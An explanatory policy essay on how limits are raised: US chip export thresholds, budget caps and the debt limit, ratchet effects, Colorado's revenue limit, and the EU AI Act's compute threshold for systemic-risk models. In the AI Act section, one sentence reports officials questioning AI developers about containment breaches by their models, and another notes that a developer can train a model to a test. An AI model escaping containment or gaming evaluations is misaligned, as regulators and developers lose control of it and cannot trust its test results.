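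Commerce put the policy into a rule in January 2026. The licence threshold stayed at 4,800, but officials would now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This opened the band between 4,800 and 21,000 to possible sales without raising the threshold. The 1997 duty covers the notification level for digital computers, not the way officials judge applications for chips, so it did not require a report on foreign supply, military uses or security.

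The rule did address a weakness of the old system. The MTOPS thresholds had set no limit on quantity, so a buyer could link as many slower computers as it could afford. The rule capped a company's sales of each chip to China at half the volume it sold in the United States.

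## Budget caps and the ratchet effect

The 1997 export law required the President to give Congress reasons for raising a threshold. No one can hold Congress to a similar requirement when it caps its own spending, because a later Congress can change the cap with an ordinary law. The Budget Control Act of 2011 set caps for ten years, and Congress raised them in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, each time for two years.

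The caps applied to discretionary spending, the roughly 30% of the federal budget that Congress decides each year, which pays for the armed forces, national parks and much else. They were meant to reduce the deficit, which averaged 9.0% of GDP from 2009 to 2011. Lynch and Driessen (2022), in *Expiration of the Discretionary Spending Limits*, attribute those deficits to the recession and the stimulus spending that followed. The Treasury was also close to its legal borrowing limit in 2011, so President Obama and congressional leaders negotiated a law that raised that limit and capped spending.

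The original caps rose from $1,043 billion in 2012 to $1,234 billion in 2021, an increase of 18%. Consumer prices happened to rise by about as much, so these caps would have kept the buying power of discretionary spending roughly constant.

The original caps did not last long. The Act also created a joint committee to find at least $1.5 trillion of further savings, with a penalty if Congress failed to enact at least $1.2 trillion. The committee reached no agreement, so the penalty lowered the caps for 2014 to 2021 by about $91 billion a year and made automatic cuts, called sequestration, to some programmes outside the caps, including payments for Medicare services. The size of the lower caps came from dividing up the missing savings rather than from a study of what agencies needed.

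### Four raises

The table shows how far each law raised spending limits above the penalty caps, then compares the result with the caps Congress first chose in 2011. The figures for the first three laws come from *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act* (Gullo 2019), testimony by a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) official. For the 2019 law, the amount of the raise comes from the Congressional Research Service (2019), and the savings come from *Proposed Budget Agreement Could Cost $1.7 Trillion* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

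| Law | Budget years | Raise | New caps against the 2011 caps | Savings in the same law | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2014–15 | $63 billion | $126 billion lower | $85 billion | 135% |
| 2015 | 2016–17 | $80 billion | $101 billion lower | $80 billion | 100% |
| 2018 | 2018–19 | $296 billion | $114 billion higher | $38 billion | 13% |
| 2019 | 2020–21 | $322 billion | $144 billion higher | $55 billion | 17% |

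The 2013 and 2015 laws reversed only part of the penalty. They were close to margin raises, because even the raised caps were lower than those the 2011 law had originally set for those years. The 2018 law raised the caps above their original 2011 levels, so defending it required a justification beyond the 2011 bargain.

Patty Murray and Paul Ryan, who chaired the Senate and House budget committees, negotiated the 2013 raise to undo some of the automatic cuts. They addressed the original reason for the caps by finding savings elsewhere that would cover the whole raise and reduce the deficit by a further $20 billion or more, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Murray and Ryan Announce Bipartisan Budget-Conference Agreement*. The Senate wanted $1,058 billion for 2014 and the House wanted $967 billion, and the two chairs settled on $1,012 billion, about halfway.

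In 2015 the White House supported raising the caps a second time to promote economic growth and national security. The President's budget office, OMB, promised in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2015) that the relief would be "paid for in a balanced way." The public had little chance to examine that promise. In *Counsel Report on the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015*, a history of the law, House Budget Committee lawyer Restuccia (2018) found no public record of who wrote it. No committee held a hearing on the final text. Party leaders put the text into an existing bill about the appeal rights of tax-exempt organisations, which both chambers had already passed in some form. The House Rules Committee reported the terms of debate at 12:21 a.m. on 28 October, and the House approved the bill the same day. The chairman of the House Budget Committee had offered to join the talks, but the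 Speaker told him to "stand down," according to Budget Counsel's *BBA 2015 (Contents)*.

The case for the 2018 raise was mostly military. OMB's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2018) described it as a step towards rebuilding the armed forces after years of dangerous cuts. That reason applied only to the $165 billion for defence. The law also added $131 billion for everything else, which OMB said in the same statement was more than the administration thought necessary. The Senate Republican Leader's *Bipartisan Budget Act* (2018) listed uses for some of it, such as $20 billion for infrastructure and $6 billion against opioid addiction. The rest was largely a concession to win the Democratic votes the bill needed in the Senate.

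By 2019 supporters were defending the new raise by pointing to the previous one. Without a new law the caps would have fallen back to the penalty level, and the House Budget Committee Democrats' *The Budget Agreement to Raise the Caps* (2019) warned that this would cut defence by 11% and other programmes by 9% from their 2019 levels. But the 2019 caps were high only because Congress had raised them the year before. The negotiators wrote that the new caps would eliminate the automatic cuts for two years and add "a slight increase," according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bipartisan Budget Agreement for Fiscal Years 2020 and 2021* (2019). The raise was $322 billion, about $143 billion more than was needed to eliminate the automatic cuts, and that increase was slight only in comparison with the 2019 caps.

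### Where the savings came from

The offset percentages for 2013 and 2015 overstate how fully Congress paid for the spending increases. CBO counts savings over ten years, so Congress could raise spending at once and pay for it much later. The 2015 law, for example, took $14 billion of its savings in 2025 by extending the automatic cuts to programmes outside the caps. *Analysis of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted only 30% of the new spending as offset.

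In all four laws, Congress paid for relief from one part of the 2011 penalty by extending the other part, the automatic cuts. These cuts were due to end in 2021, and successive laws moved the date to 2023, 2025, 2027 and 2029.

Congress also reversed some savings soon after counting them. The 2013 law trimmed the annual pension increases of military retirees under 62. Congress then exempted everyone who had joined before 2014 and extended the automatic cuts by another year. The 2015 law lowered the return that crop insurers could earn from about 14.5% to 8.9%, but Congress repealed that change the following month.

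In 2019 the negotiators announced savings of $77.4 billion "as scored by the Congressional Budget Office," but CBO's published estimate was $55 billion. According to CRFB's *Budget Deal's Offsets Don't Even Cover The Interest*, all of it would come in 2028 and 2029 and would cover only 58% of the interest on the extra spending.

### Did the justification get thinner?

Judged by savings, the standard for raising the caps did fall. Congress offset the 2013 and 2015 raises, at least on paper, but did not offset most of the 2018 and 2019 raises. The drop came in a single step in 2018, though the original reason for the caps, concern about deficits, had not weakened and deficits were growing again. The deficit was about 2.4% of GDP in 2015, when Congress was still offsetting its raises. In early 2019, CBO projected that deficits would average 4.4% of GDP over the next decade, compared with 2.9%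 over the previous 50 years.

Repetition may have helped, but four laws are too few to separate its effect from that of changes in who held power. In 2013 and 2015 a Republican House was bargaining with a Democratic President, and savings were part of the deal. In 2018 Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, and had just cut taxes. *Rest In Peace, Budget Control Act*, by the National Taxpayers Union, which favours lower taxes, blames both parties. In its account, Republicans wanted more for defence, Democrats asked for similar increases elsewhere, and the raises of 2013, 2015 and 2018 made the lower caps for 2020 and 2021 politically impossible.

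The figures support the last part of that argument only for the 2019 law. Before the 2018 law, the cap was due to fall slightly, from $1,070 billion to $1,065 billion, yet Congress raised it by $143 billion. Before the 2019 law, it was due to fall by $126 billion in one year, so three quarters of that law's increase for 2020 went to keeping the cap at the level Congress had chosen in 2018.

Deadlines made scrutiny harder too. Congress passed the 2013, 2015 and 2018 laws after the first budget year they covered had begun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*. Agencies were waiting for their money by then, so refusing to raise the caps would have been disruptive.

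Supporters of the raises had a good argument that the dollar figures overstated them. Brookings' *The big budget deal is no big deal* calculates that, after adjusting for inflation, the 2019 deal raised the cap by 1.1% in 2020 but left it 0.7% below the 2019 level in 2021, or 2.1% below it per person. *Discretionary Spending Headed to Historic Low Even with Budget Agreement Boost*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that defends spending on poorer households, adds that discretionary spending would still be near its lowest share of the economy on record. Over the whole decade the cap rose by 24%, from $1,043 billion to $1,298 billion, or about 5% after inflation. Most of the dollar increase therefore only kept pace with prices. That supports the raises only if prices are the right measure, and a deficit hawk would compare spending with tax revenue instead.

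The 2019 raise also increased projected spending for every year after 2021, when no cap applied, because CBO has to assume that uncapped discretionary spending grows with inflation from its latest level. CBO's *An Update to the Budget and Economic Outlook* put the effect at $1.5 trillion over ten years before interest, nearly five times the raise itself. A later Congress was free to spend less, but legislators measure proposed cuts against the projection, so a return to the old level would have appeared in the official figures as a very large cut.

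Congress mostly exceeded the original limits without raising them. The Act let spending go above the caps if Congress and the President labelled it as war funding or emergency spending, with no ceiling on either. Between 2012 and 2019, spending under those two labels came to about $903 billion by Gullo's figures, more than twice what the changes to the caps had added by then. The war funding label, "overseas contingency operations", was meant for wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the Act did not strictly define it. CBO estimated that about $50 billion a year of this money paid for the Defense Department's lasting activities, which belonged in its ordinary budget.

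Congress let the caps expire after 2021. In June 2023 it set new ones for 2024 and 2025 (OMB, *Frequently Asked Questions Related to Fiscal Year 2024 Discretionary Spending Limits*, 2023), again in a law that dealt with the debt limit.

### The debt limit

The federal debt limit caps how much the Treasury may owe in total. In 1939 Congress set the first overall limit at $45 billion, and since July 2025 it has been $41.1 trillion. According to CRFB's *Debt Ceiling Q&A*, the limit tripled in the 1980s to nearly $3 trillion, then doubled in the 1990s and again in the 2000s.

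Supporters of raising the debt limit usually argue that a raise avoids default. By the time the Treasury reaches the limit, Congress has already approved the spending and set the taxes, so the government can't pay all its bills unless the Treasury borrows the difference. This argument doesn't depend on whether the higher debt is safe, and it would support a limit of $50 trillion or $100 trillion as well as it supports one of $41.1 trillion.

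Since 2013 Congress has often suspended the debt limit instead of choosing a new figure. The Treasury borrows what it needs during the suspension, and when it ends, the limit returns at its old level plus whatever the Treasury has borrowed. The 2019 budget deal suspended the limit for two years. The limit does not restrain borrowing during a suspension, and nobody has to justify the new limit because the amount borrowed determines it.

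The July 2025 law went back to a fixed dollar limit and raised it by $5 trillion. By December 2026 the debt had reached $40.8 trillion, according to *The U.S. national debt has reached a record $40.8 trillion*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, expects the Treasury to reach the limit in February or March 2027 and possibly run out of money by August, according to TASS's *US could reach debt limit by February 2027*, which cites the New York Times.

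### Spending that stays up after a crisis

Critics of these raises often call them a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Economists use the word for at least three processes that have different causes, and one of these processes pushes limits down.

The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described the best-known process in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). British government spending rose from about 9% of national output in 1890 to about 37% in 1955, and much of the rise came in jumps during the two world wars. They thought that voters' ideas of a tolerable tax burden limit spending in peacetime. In a war, people accept taxes they would have refused before, and get used to them. Wars also expose problems, such as the poor health of recruits, that governments then feel bound to address. When peace returns, military spending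 falls, and civilian spending replaces part of it. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, extended the idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), focusing more on power than on money. In an emergency, officials gain authority over prices, wages, banks or trade, and courts and voters accept it. Most of the authority lapses afterwards, but some remains, and people come to see it as normal. In March 1933, for example, President Roosevelt closed every American bank under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 for trade with wartime enemies.

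Karen Rasler and William Thompson tested the ratchet effect in spending in *War Making and State Making* (1985), using long records from Britain, the United States, France and Japan. They found that the largest wars, which drew in the great powers, left spending and taxes permanently higher, while smaller wars mostly did not. In a 1993 article on American federal spending, Randall Holcombe found little evidence of ratchets in the twentieth century.

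These tests are difficult because they need an estimate of what spending would have been without the crisis. If spending was already rising, it will be higher after a war than before it even if the war had no lasting effect. The result also depends on the end date. American federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948, which looks like an almost complete reversal. By 1953, during the Korean War, it was about 20%. A researcher could attribute that increase to the Second World War or to the new conflict, and the totals alone can't show which is right. Higgs's version is even harder to test, because there is no agreed measure of government authority, and powers that officials hold in reserve don't add to spending.

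The recession of 2007–2009 also gives mixed evidence for the ratchet effect. By Lynch and Driessen's figures, federal spending averaged 23.7% of GDP from 2009 to 2011 and 20.7% from 2012 to 2019, close to its average of 20.3% over the half-century to 2019. Most of the rise reversed, partly because of the 2011 caps. The war exception to the caps fits Higgs's ratchet better, because the Defense Department kept using it for ordinary costs as the wars shrank. During the Korean and Vietnam wars, by contrast, the government moved almost all war spending into the regular budget, where Congress could weigh it against other spending.

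A crisis may well justify raising a limit, but that justification ends with the crisis. To avoid this kind of ratchet, someone then has to check whether there is another reason to keep the higher limit.

### Targets that follow results

A different ratchet operated in Soviet planning. When a factory beat its target, planners would set a higher one the next year, so sensible managers avoided beating it by much. Joseph Berliner, who interviewed Soviet émigrés for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), described the practice, and Martin Weitzman modeled it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980).

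Suppose a factory earns a bonus *b* for each unit above its target, and the planner raises the next target by a fraction λ of any excess. One more unit today earns *b*. It also raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase costs the factory some bonus. If the factory discounts the future at a rate *r*, those losses add up to *b*λ/(*r* + λ). The extra unit is therefore worth only

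*b* − *b*λ/(*r* + λ) = *b* × *r*/(*r* + λ).

If the discount rate is 10% and the planner adds 30% of any excess to the target, the effective incentive is 0.1/0.4, or a quarter, of the bonus, so a promised $100 motivates only as much as $25 would if the target stayed fixed.

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed rule, so a planner who understood the problem could solve it by offering $400. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole ruled out that solution in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985). Their planner does not know whether a factory is efficient, learns something from its output, and cannot promise to ignore what it has learned. Once an efficient factory reveals itself, the planner's best move is to demand more. The factory expects this and behaves like an inefficient one, unless the planner pays it enough at the start to make revealing its efficiency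 worthwhile.

Evidence for this ratchet is fairly good, though its strength depends on the setting. Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos (2011) studied the store managers of a retail chain and found that managers who had sold well in the first three quarters eased off in the fourth, which helped keep their next targets down. Hugh Macartney (2016) examined a bonus scheme in North Carolina in which pupils' earlier test scores set the targets for later years. Schools that kept their pupils for more grades had more to lose from high early scores, and Macartney found signs that these schools held back.

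The effect is less reliable in laboratory experiments. Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval (2011) found that workers hid their ability when they were tied to one employer, but that the effect almost vanished when either workers or employers had to compete. David Cooper and colleagues (1999) found that many of the Chinese students and factory managers in their experiments learned to hold back only with experience. In field studies, a manager who sells less in December after a good autumn may be tired or short of stock, and researchers have to rule that out from the records.

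The same problem arises whenever an authority sets a limit by looking at how people behaved under the last one. If a regulator cuts a factory's permitted emissions to whatever it emitted last year, the factory has a reason not to clean up early. Similarly, a department has a reason to spend its whole budget if leaving money unspent may mean getting less next time. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) found that American federal agencies spend 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week, and that the technology projects they buy then get worse ratings. Expiring funds explain much of that rush, since an agency usually loses what it has not committed by the deadline. But past spending is still poor evidence for setting the next limit if the spenders know it will be used that way.

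### Colorado's limit on revenue

Colorado's voters put the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights into the state constitution in 1992. It limits the state's annual revenue growth to inflation plus population growth. The state must refund anything above the limit unless voters let it keep the money. Tax increases also need voter approval.

The formula adjusted this limit automatically for changes in prices and population. The problem was that it applied each year's growth to the previous year's limit or the previous year's actual revenue, whichever was lower.

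Suppose revenue and the limit both begin at 100 and the formula allows 4% growth a year. The limit in year one is 104, but a recession cuts revenue to 90. The limit for year two is then 90 × 1.04, or 93.6. Without the recession, it would have been 100 × 1.04 × 1.04, or 108.2. The table continues the example through a recovery and a second recession. Its last column shows the limits under a rule that always calculates growth from the previous limit.

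| Year | What the taxes bring in | Limit under the 1992 rule | Limit if each starts from the last limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 104.0 | 104.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 93.6 | 108.2 |
| 3 | 106 | 97.3 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 112 | 101.2 | 117.0 |
| 5 | 104 | 105.3 | 121.7 |
| 6 | 100 | 108.2 | 126.5 |
| 7 | | 104.0 | 131.6 |

In years two to four the economy has recovered, but the state has to refund about 26 in total because the limit is still based on the bad year's revenue. In years five and six revenue falls short of even the reduced limit, and the base drops again. By year seven the limit is back where it stood in year one, although prices and population have grown by about 27% since then. Good years cannot make up for this because the limit can rise by no more than 4%, however fast revenue grows.

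Something like this happened after the 2001 recession. The revenue that counted towards the limit fell from about $8.9 billion in the 2001 budget year to about $7.7 billion two years later, and the lower figure became the new base for the limit. During the recovery, the state faced having to refund revenue while it was still short of money for the services it had cut.

Governor Bill Owens, a Republican who had supported the 1992 amendment, joined Democrats in backing Referendum C, which about 52% of voters approved in November 2005. It let the state keep all its revenue for five years, up to the 2010 budget year. The limit after that started from the highest annual revenue in those five years and grew with inflation and population. Each later limit was based on the previous limit, regardless of how much the state had actually collected. Revenue was highest in 2008, just before the next recession,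 so the fall in revenue that followed did not lower the new limit.

In the example, a measure like Referendum C covering years two to six would take year four's 112 as the base and add three years of growth. The limit for year seven would be 112 × 1.04³, or 126.0, compared with 104.0 under the 1992 rule and 131.6 under a rule without any ratchet.

Whether this was a tracking raise depends on what the 1992 limit was for. Under the amendment, judges are to prefer the reading that will "restrain most the growth of government." If the aim was to stop the state government growing faster than population and prices, Referendum C repaired the limit, because the old rule had made the government smaller with every recession. Opponents, including the amendment's author, Douglas Bruce, regarded Referendum C as a way around the limit. They had a point about the base, because the highest year of five may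 be a boom year. If revenue in year four had reached 120, the limit for year seven would have been 135.0, higher than if the recession had never happened.

The amendment forced the state to make its case in public. Governor Owens and his allies had to explain to voters why the old base was wrong, and they could have lost. Legislators did lose in 2019, when about 54% of voters rejected their request to keep all revenue above the limit permanently. The legislature has also moved the limit since then without asking voters. It lowered the base by $200 million in 2017 and added back about $225 million in 2021, which was the earlier cut adjusted for four years of growth. This increase stayed within what voters had accepted in 2005.

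## The EU AI Act's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets a threshold for AI models of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must keep the threshold up to date, but unlike Colorado's revenue limit, the threshold doesn't move by a formula.

France and Germany want a higher threshold, but whether it should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover whichever models are currently the most advanced, it should rise if those models use more and more compute. But a threshold meant to cover any model that reaches a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient. The Act partly reflects both purposes.

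### What changes above 10^25

Article 51 of the Act concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some count as models "with systemic risk" and carry extra duties. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can establish this with tests, but tests take time and developers can dispute them, so the law also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

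A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. Developers below the threshold mainly have to document their models and respect copyright. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, explains that those above it must also assess risks, test the model by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, protect it against hackers and report serious incidents.

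Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By November officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every containment breach by their models (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

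If the threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations, the Commission could still designate models between the two figures as posing systemic risk. It can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. At present, the developer of a model in this range must notify the Commission and, if it objects to designation, show that its model is an exception. After a raise, officials would usually have to find the model and make the case for designating it.

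### Why lawmakers count operations

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published measurements showing that language models' prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as model size, training data and compute increased. Later models have broadly followed this pattern, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability.

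*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, sets out the legal case for using compute as the measure. They argue that compute is linked to capability and that regulators can express it as a number, know it early and check it from outside. Benchmark results are also numbers, but they come later, because a developer has to build the model before testing it, and they are harder to check from outside, because the developer can train the model for the test.

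Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. About two of these are used to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Austria's regulator arrived at the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

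An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a developer needs about 3,200 chips running for three months to reach 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much.

Compute is not the only source of capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists techniques that let a developer stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of one. A developer can also let a model work longer on each answer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training for a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 for a model that makes repeated attempts. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviewed counts compute used after training. Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari would keep the threshold as a first filter,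 with closer checks for the models it catches.

Negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The Commission explained that this figure captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best known of these, took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, roughly twice the threshold. The negotiators therefore set the threshold relative to the leading models, and nobody offered a study showing that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP.

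However, the Act's definition of systemic risk is partly hazard-based. It refers to harm to public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, and a model's potential to cause such harm does not shrink when another developer releases a better one. A model that could help a criminal make a pathogen in 2023 could still do so after the release of ten stronger models.

### How the Commission can move the number

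Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments to consider. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which favours a lower threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers pass any fixed threshold, which favours a higher one if the aim is to single out a few leading models. The Act does not specify which development should count for more.

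The European Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, which amends less essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The Commission lists the threshold among the few parts of the Act it can change this way in its answers to common questions about the Act. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more.

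Either Parliament or the Council can stop the change by objecting. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of population. If neither gathers enough votes, the new number takes effect. Blocking a change is still easier for legislators than under the American export law of 1997, because the Commission cannot veto an objection.

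The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also withdraw it at any time.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires every legal act to state the reasons on which it is based. For a general rule, the Court of Justice normally accepts a preamble that describes the situation and the aims, and does not demand a justification for every technical choice. An act raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 could probably meet this duty with a few paragraphs about the growth of leading models, without discussing each kind of model between the two thresholds.

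Judges can ask for more when they review the substance. In 2006, in *Spain v Council*, the Court of Justice struck down a reform of cotton subsidies because the Council could not show that it had considered all the relevant facts. It had left out some labour costs and had not studied whether cotton-processing plants would survive. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a Commission delegated act classifying a form of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen, because officials had made an obvious error in how they relied on a scientific study. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2025. These cases suggest that, to raise the threshold, the Commission would need a defensible account of the state of the art, including the evidence that algorithms have improved.

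Someone would also have to sue before a court could review the change. Member states, Parliament and the Council can challenge a delegated act without showing a personal stake. A company or campaign group generally has to show that the act directly changes its own legal position. The titanium dioxide makers could show this, but a safety group objecting to a higher AI threshold probably could not, because the change would only remove duties from others. American voters faced a similar obstacle when they challenged the doubling of donation limits.

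### The push for a higher number

By the middle of 2025, officials and experts widely regarded the 10^25 threshold as out of date, but they disagreed about how to change it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The Act covers the French company Mistral, among others.

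Easing that burden is a legitimate aim, but under Article 51 a Commission delegated act moving the threshold would have to rest on the state of the art, even if governments wanted it to help their industries. EU courts can annul an act that an institution adopted for a purpose other than its lawful one, though challengers rarely prove that it did.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the Commission's code of practice for these models, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. A fuller right of rebuttal could let a developer use test results to show that its model is well behind the leaders. The Commission could then exempt models that the threshold wrongly captured, and would have less need to raise it. Rebuttal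 would not address dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

The number of models expected to cross the threshold is a good practical reason for some change. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They estimated that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI also concludes, from its own projections, that a regulator with a fixed compute threshold must either oversee a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

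The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, cannot deal with each one quickly because it has to read risk assessments and incident reports. If there are many models, its staff could miss a serious problem while working through papers about models that nobody considers advanced.

The Commission has moved slowly. In July 2025 it issued guidelines for developers of models with systemic risk, partly to answer complaints about the burden, as Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported. Later that month it was planning to brief member states on an update on 18 September, and it preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law. In October its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies on regulating general-purpose models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models'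 capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported that they covered compute thresholds and criteria that could be used alongside them, such as safety benchmarks and a model's reach.

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order is a problem for the argument that raising the threshold would be harmless because officials can still designate models individually. If the threshold were raised, officials would depend more on those criteria.

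In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

The EU amended the AI Act that summer, in a law of 8 July 2026 that postponed some duties and simplified others. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, lists no changes between Article 50 and Article 56, so the threshold in Article 51 stayed the same. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents the package as reducing burdens without lowering protection. In September Ansari still listed the EU's 10^25 threshold as in force. The Commission has not adopted a delegated act to change the figure, which still stands in December 2026.

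### What a raise to 10^26 would rest on

Suppose the Commission proposes raising the threshold to 10^26. If the reason for the threshold is frontier-relative, this would be a tracking raise, so the Commission would need to measure the leading models and show that the threshold had fallen behind them. The largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. If the threshold were the same fraction of that run as it was of GPT-4's, it would now be about 2.4×10^26. Under Kumar and Manning's relative definition, it would be a tenth of the largest run, or 5×10^25, which is below the proposed 10^26 rather than above it.

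A hazard-based reason requires an estimate of how much less compute a developer now needs to match a model from 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms had become about six times as efficient each year. Most AI tests become too easy within months or years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. Ho and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that places many tests and AI models on a single scale, even if two models never took the same test, and used it to estimate how the compute behind a given score had changed over time.

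Sixfold annual gains compound to a factor of 216 over three years. A developer at the end of 2026 would therefore need about 10^25 ÷ 216, or 4.6×10^22 FLOP, to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023.

Other estimates are lower. In 2024 Ho and other researchers calculated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Their models used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. They studied only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which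 a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers, so their figure probably understates the total gain.

| What the threshold should do | Calculation | Threshold at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its 2023 ratio to a leading run | 5×10^26 ÷ 2.1 | 2.4×10^26 |
| Cover runs within a factor of ten of the largest | 5×10^26 ÷ 10 | 5×10^25 |
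| Hold capability at the 2023 level, with gains of 1.9 times a year | 10^25 ÷ 6.7 | 1.5×10^24 |
| The same, with gains of 2.8 times a year | 10^25 ÷ 22.6 | 4.4×10^23 |
| The same, with gains of six times a year | 10^25 ÷ 216 | 4.6×10^22 |

The figures in the first two rows would be higher if anyone has since completed a larger training run than Grok 4's. The hazard-based figures are all well below the current threshold, whichever estimate is right.

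The lowest figure would be unworkable on its own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally needs more than 10^23 FLOP to count as general-purpose, so a threshold of 4.6×10^22 would be below the point where the rules start to apply. At $2 per chip-hour, such a run costs about $64,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The estimate is also based on test scores, and a model that matches GPT-4's scores does not necessarily match it in every dangerous ability.

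The hazard-based argument would hold the threshold at the level of danger that 10^25 represented in 2023, but the negotiators chose that figure because it caught the leading models, and they never showed that those models were dangerous. Supporters of a raise can also point out that hundreds of millions of people have since used models of GPT-4's class without a catastrophe, which is evidence the negotiators did not have.

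GPT-4's safe record, though, is evidence about models with its level of ability, not about any model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms have improved sixfold a year, a developer using 10^25 FLOP today gets the same result as one using 2×10^27 in 2023, a hundred times GPT-4's estimated compute. The record might justify exempting new models that perform like GPT-4, which a right of rebuttal could do, but not exempting a new model just because it used the same amount of compute.

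To justify the higher threshold directly, the Commission would need evidence about models recently trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It is well placed to get this evidence because the developers of those models must send it notifications and risk assessments, although they write these while under its supervision.

### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so most public discussion relies on outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the company's compute had typically been too high.

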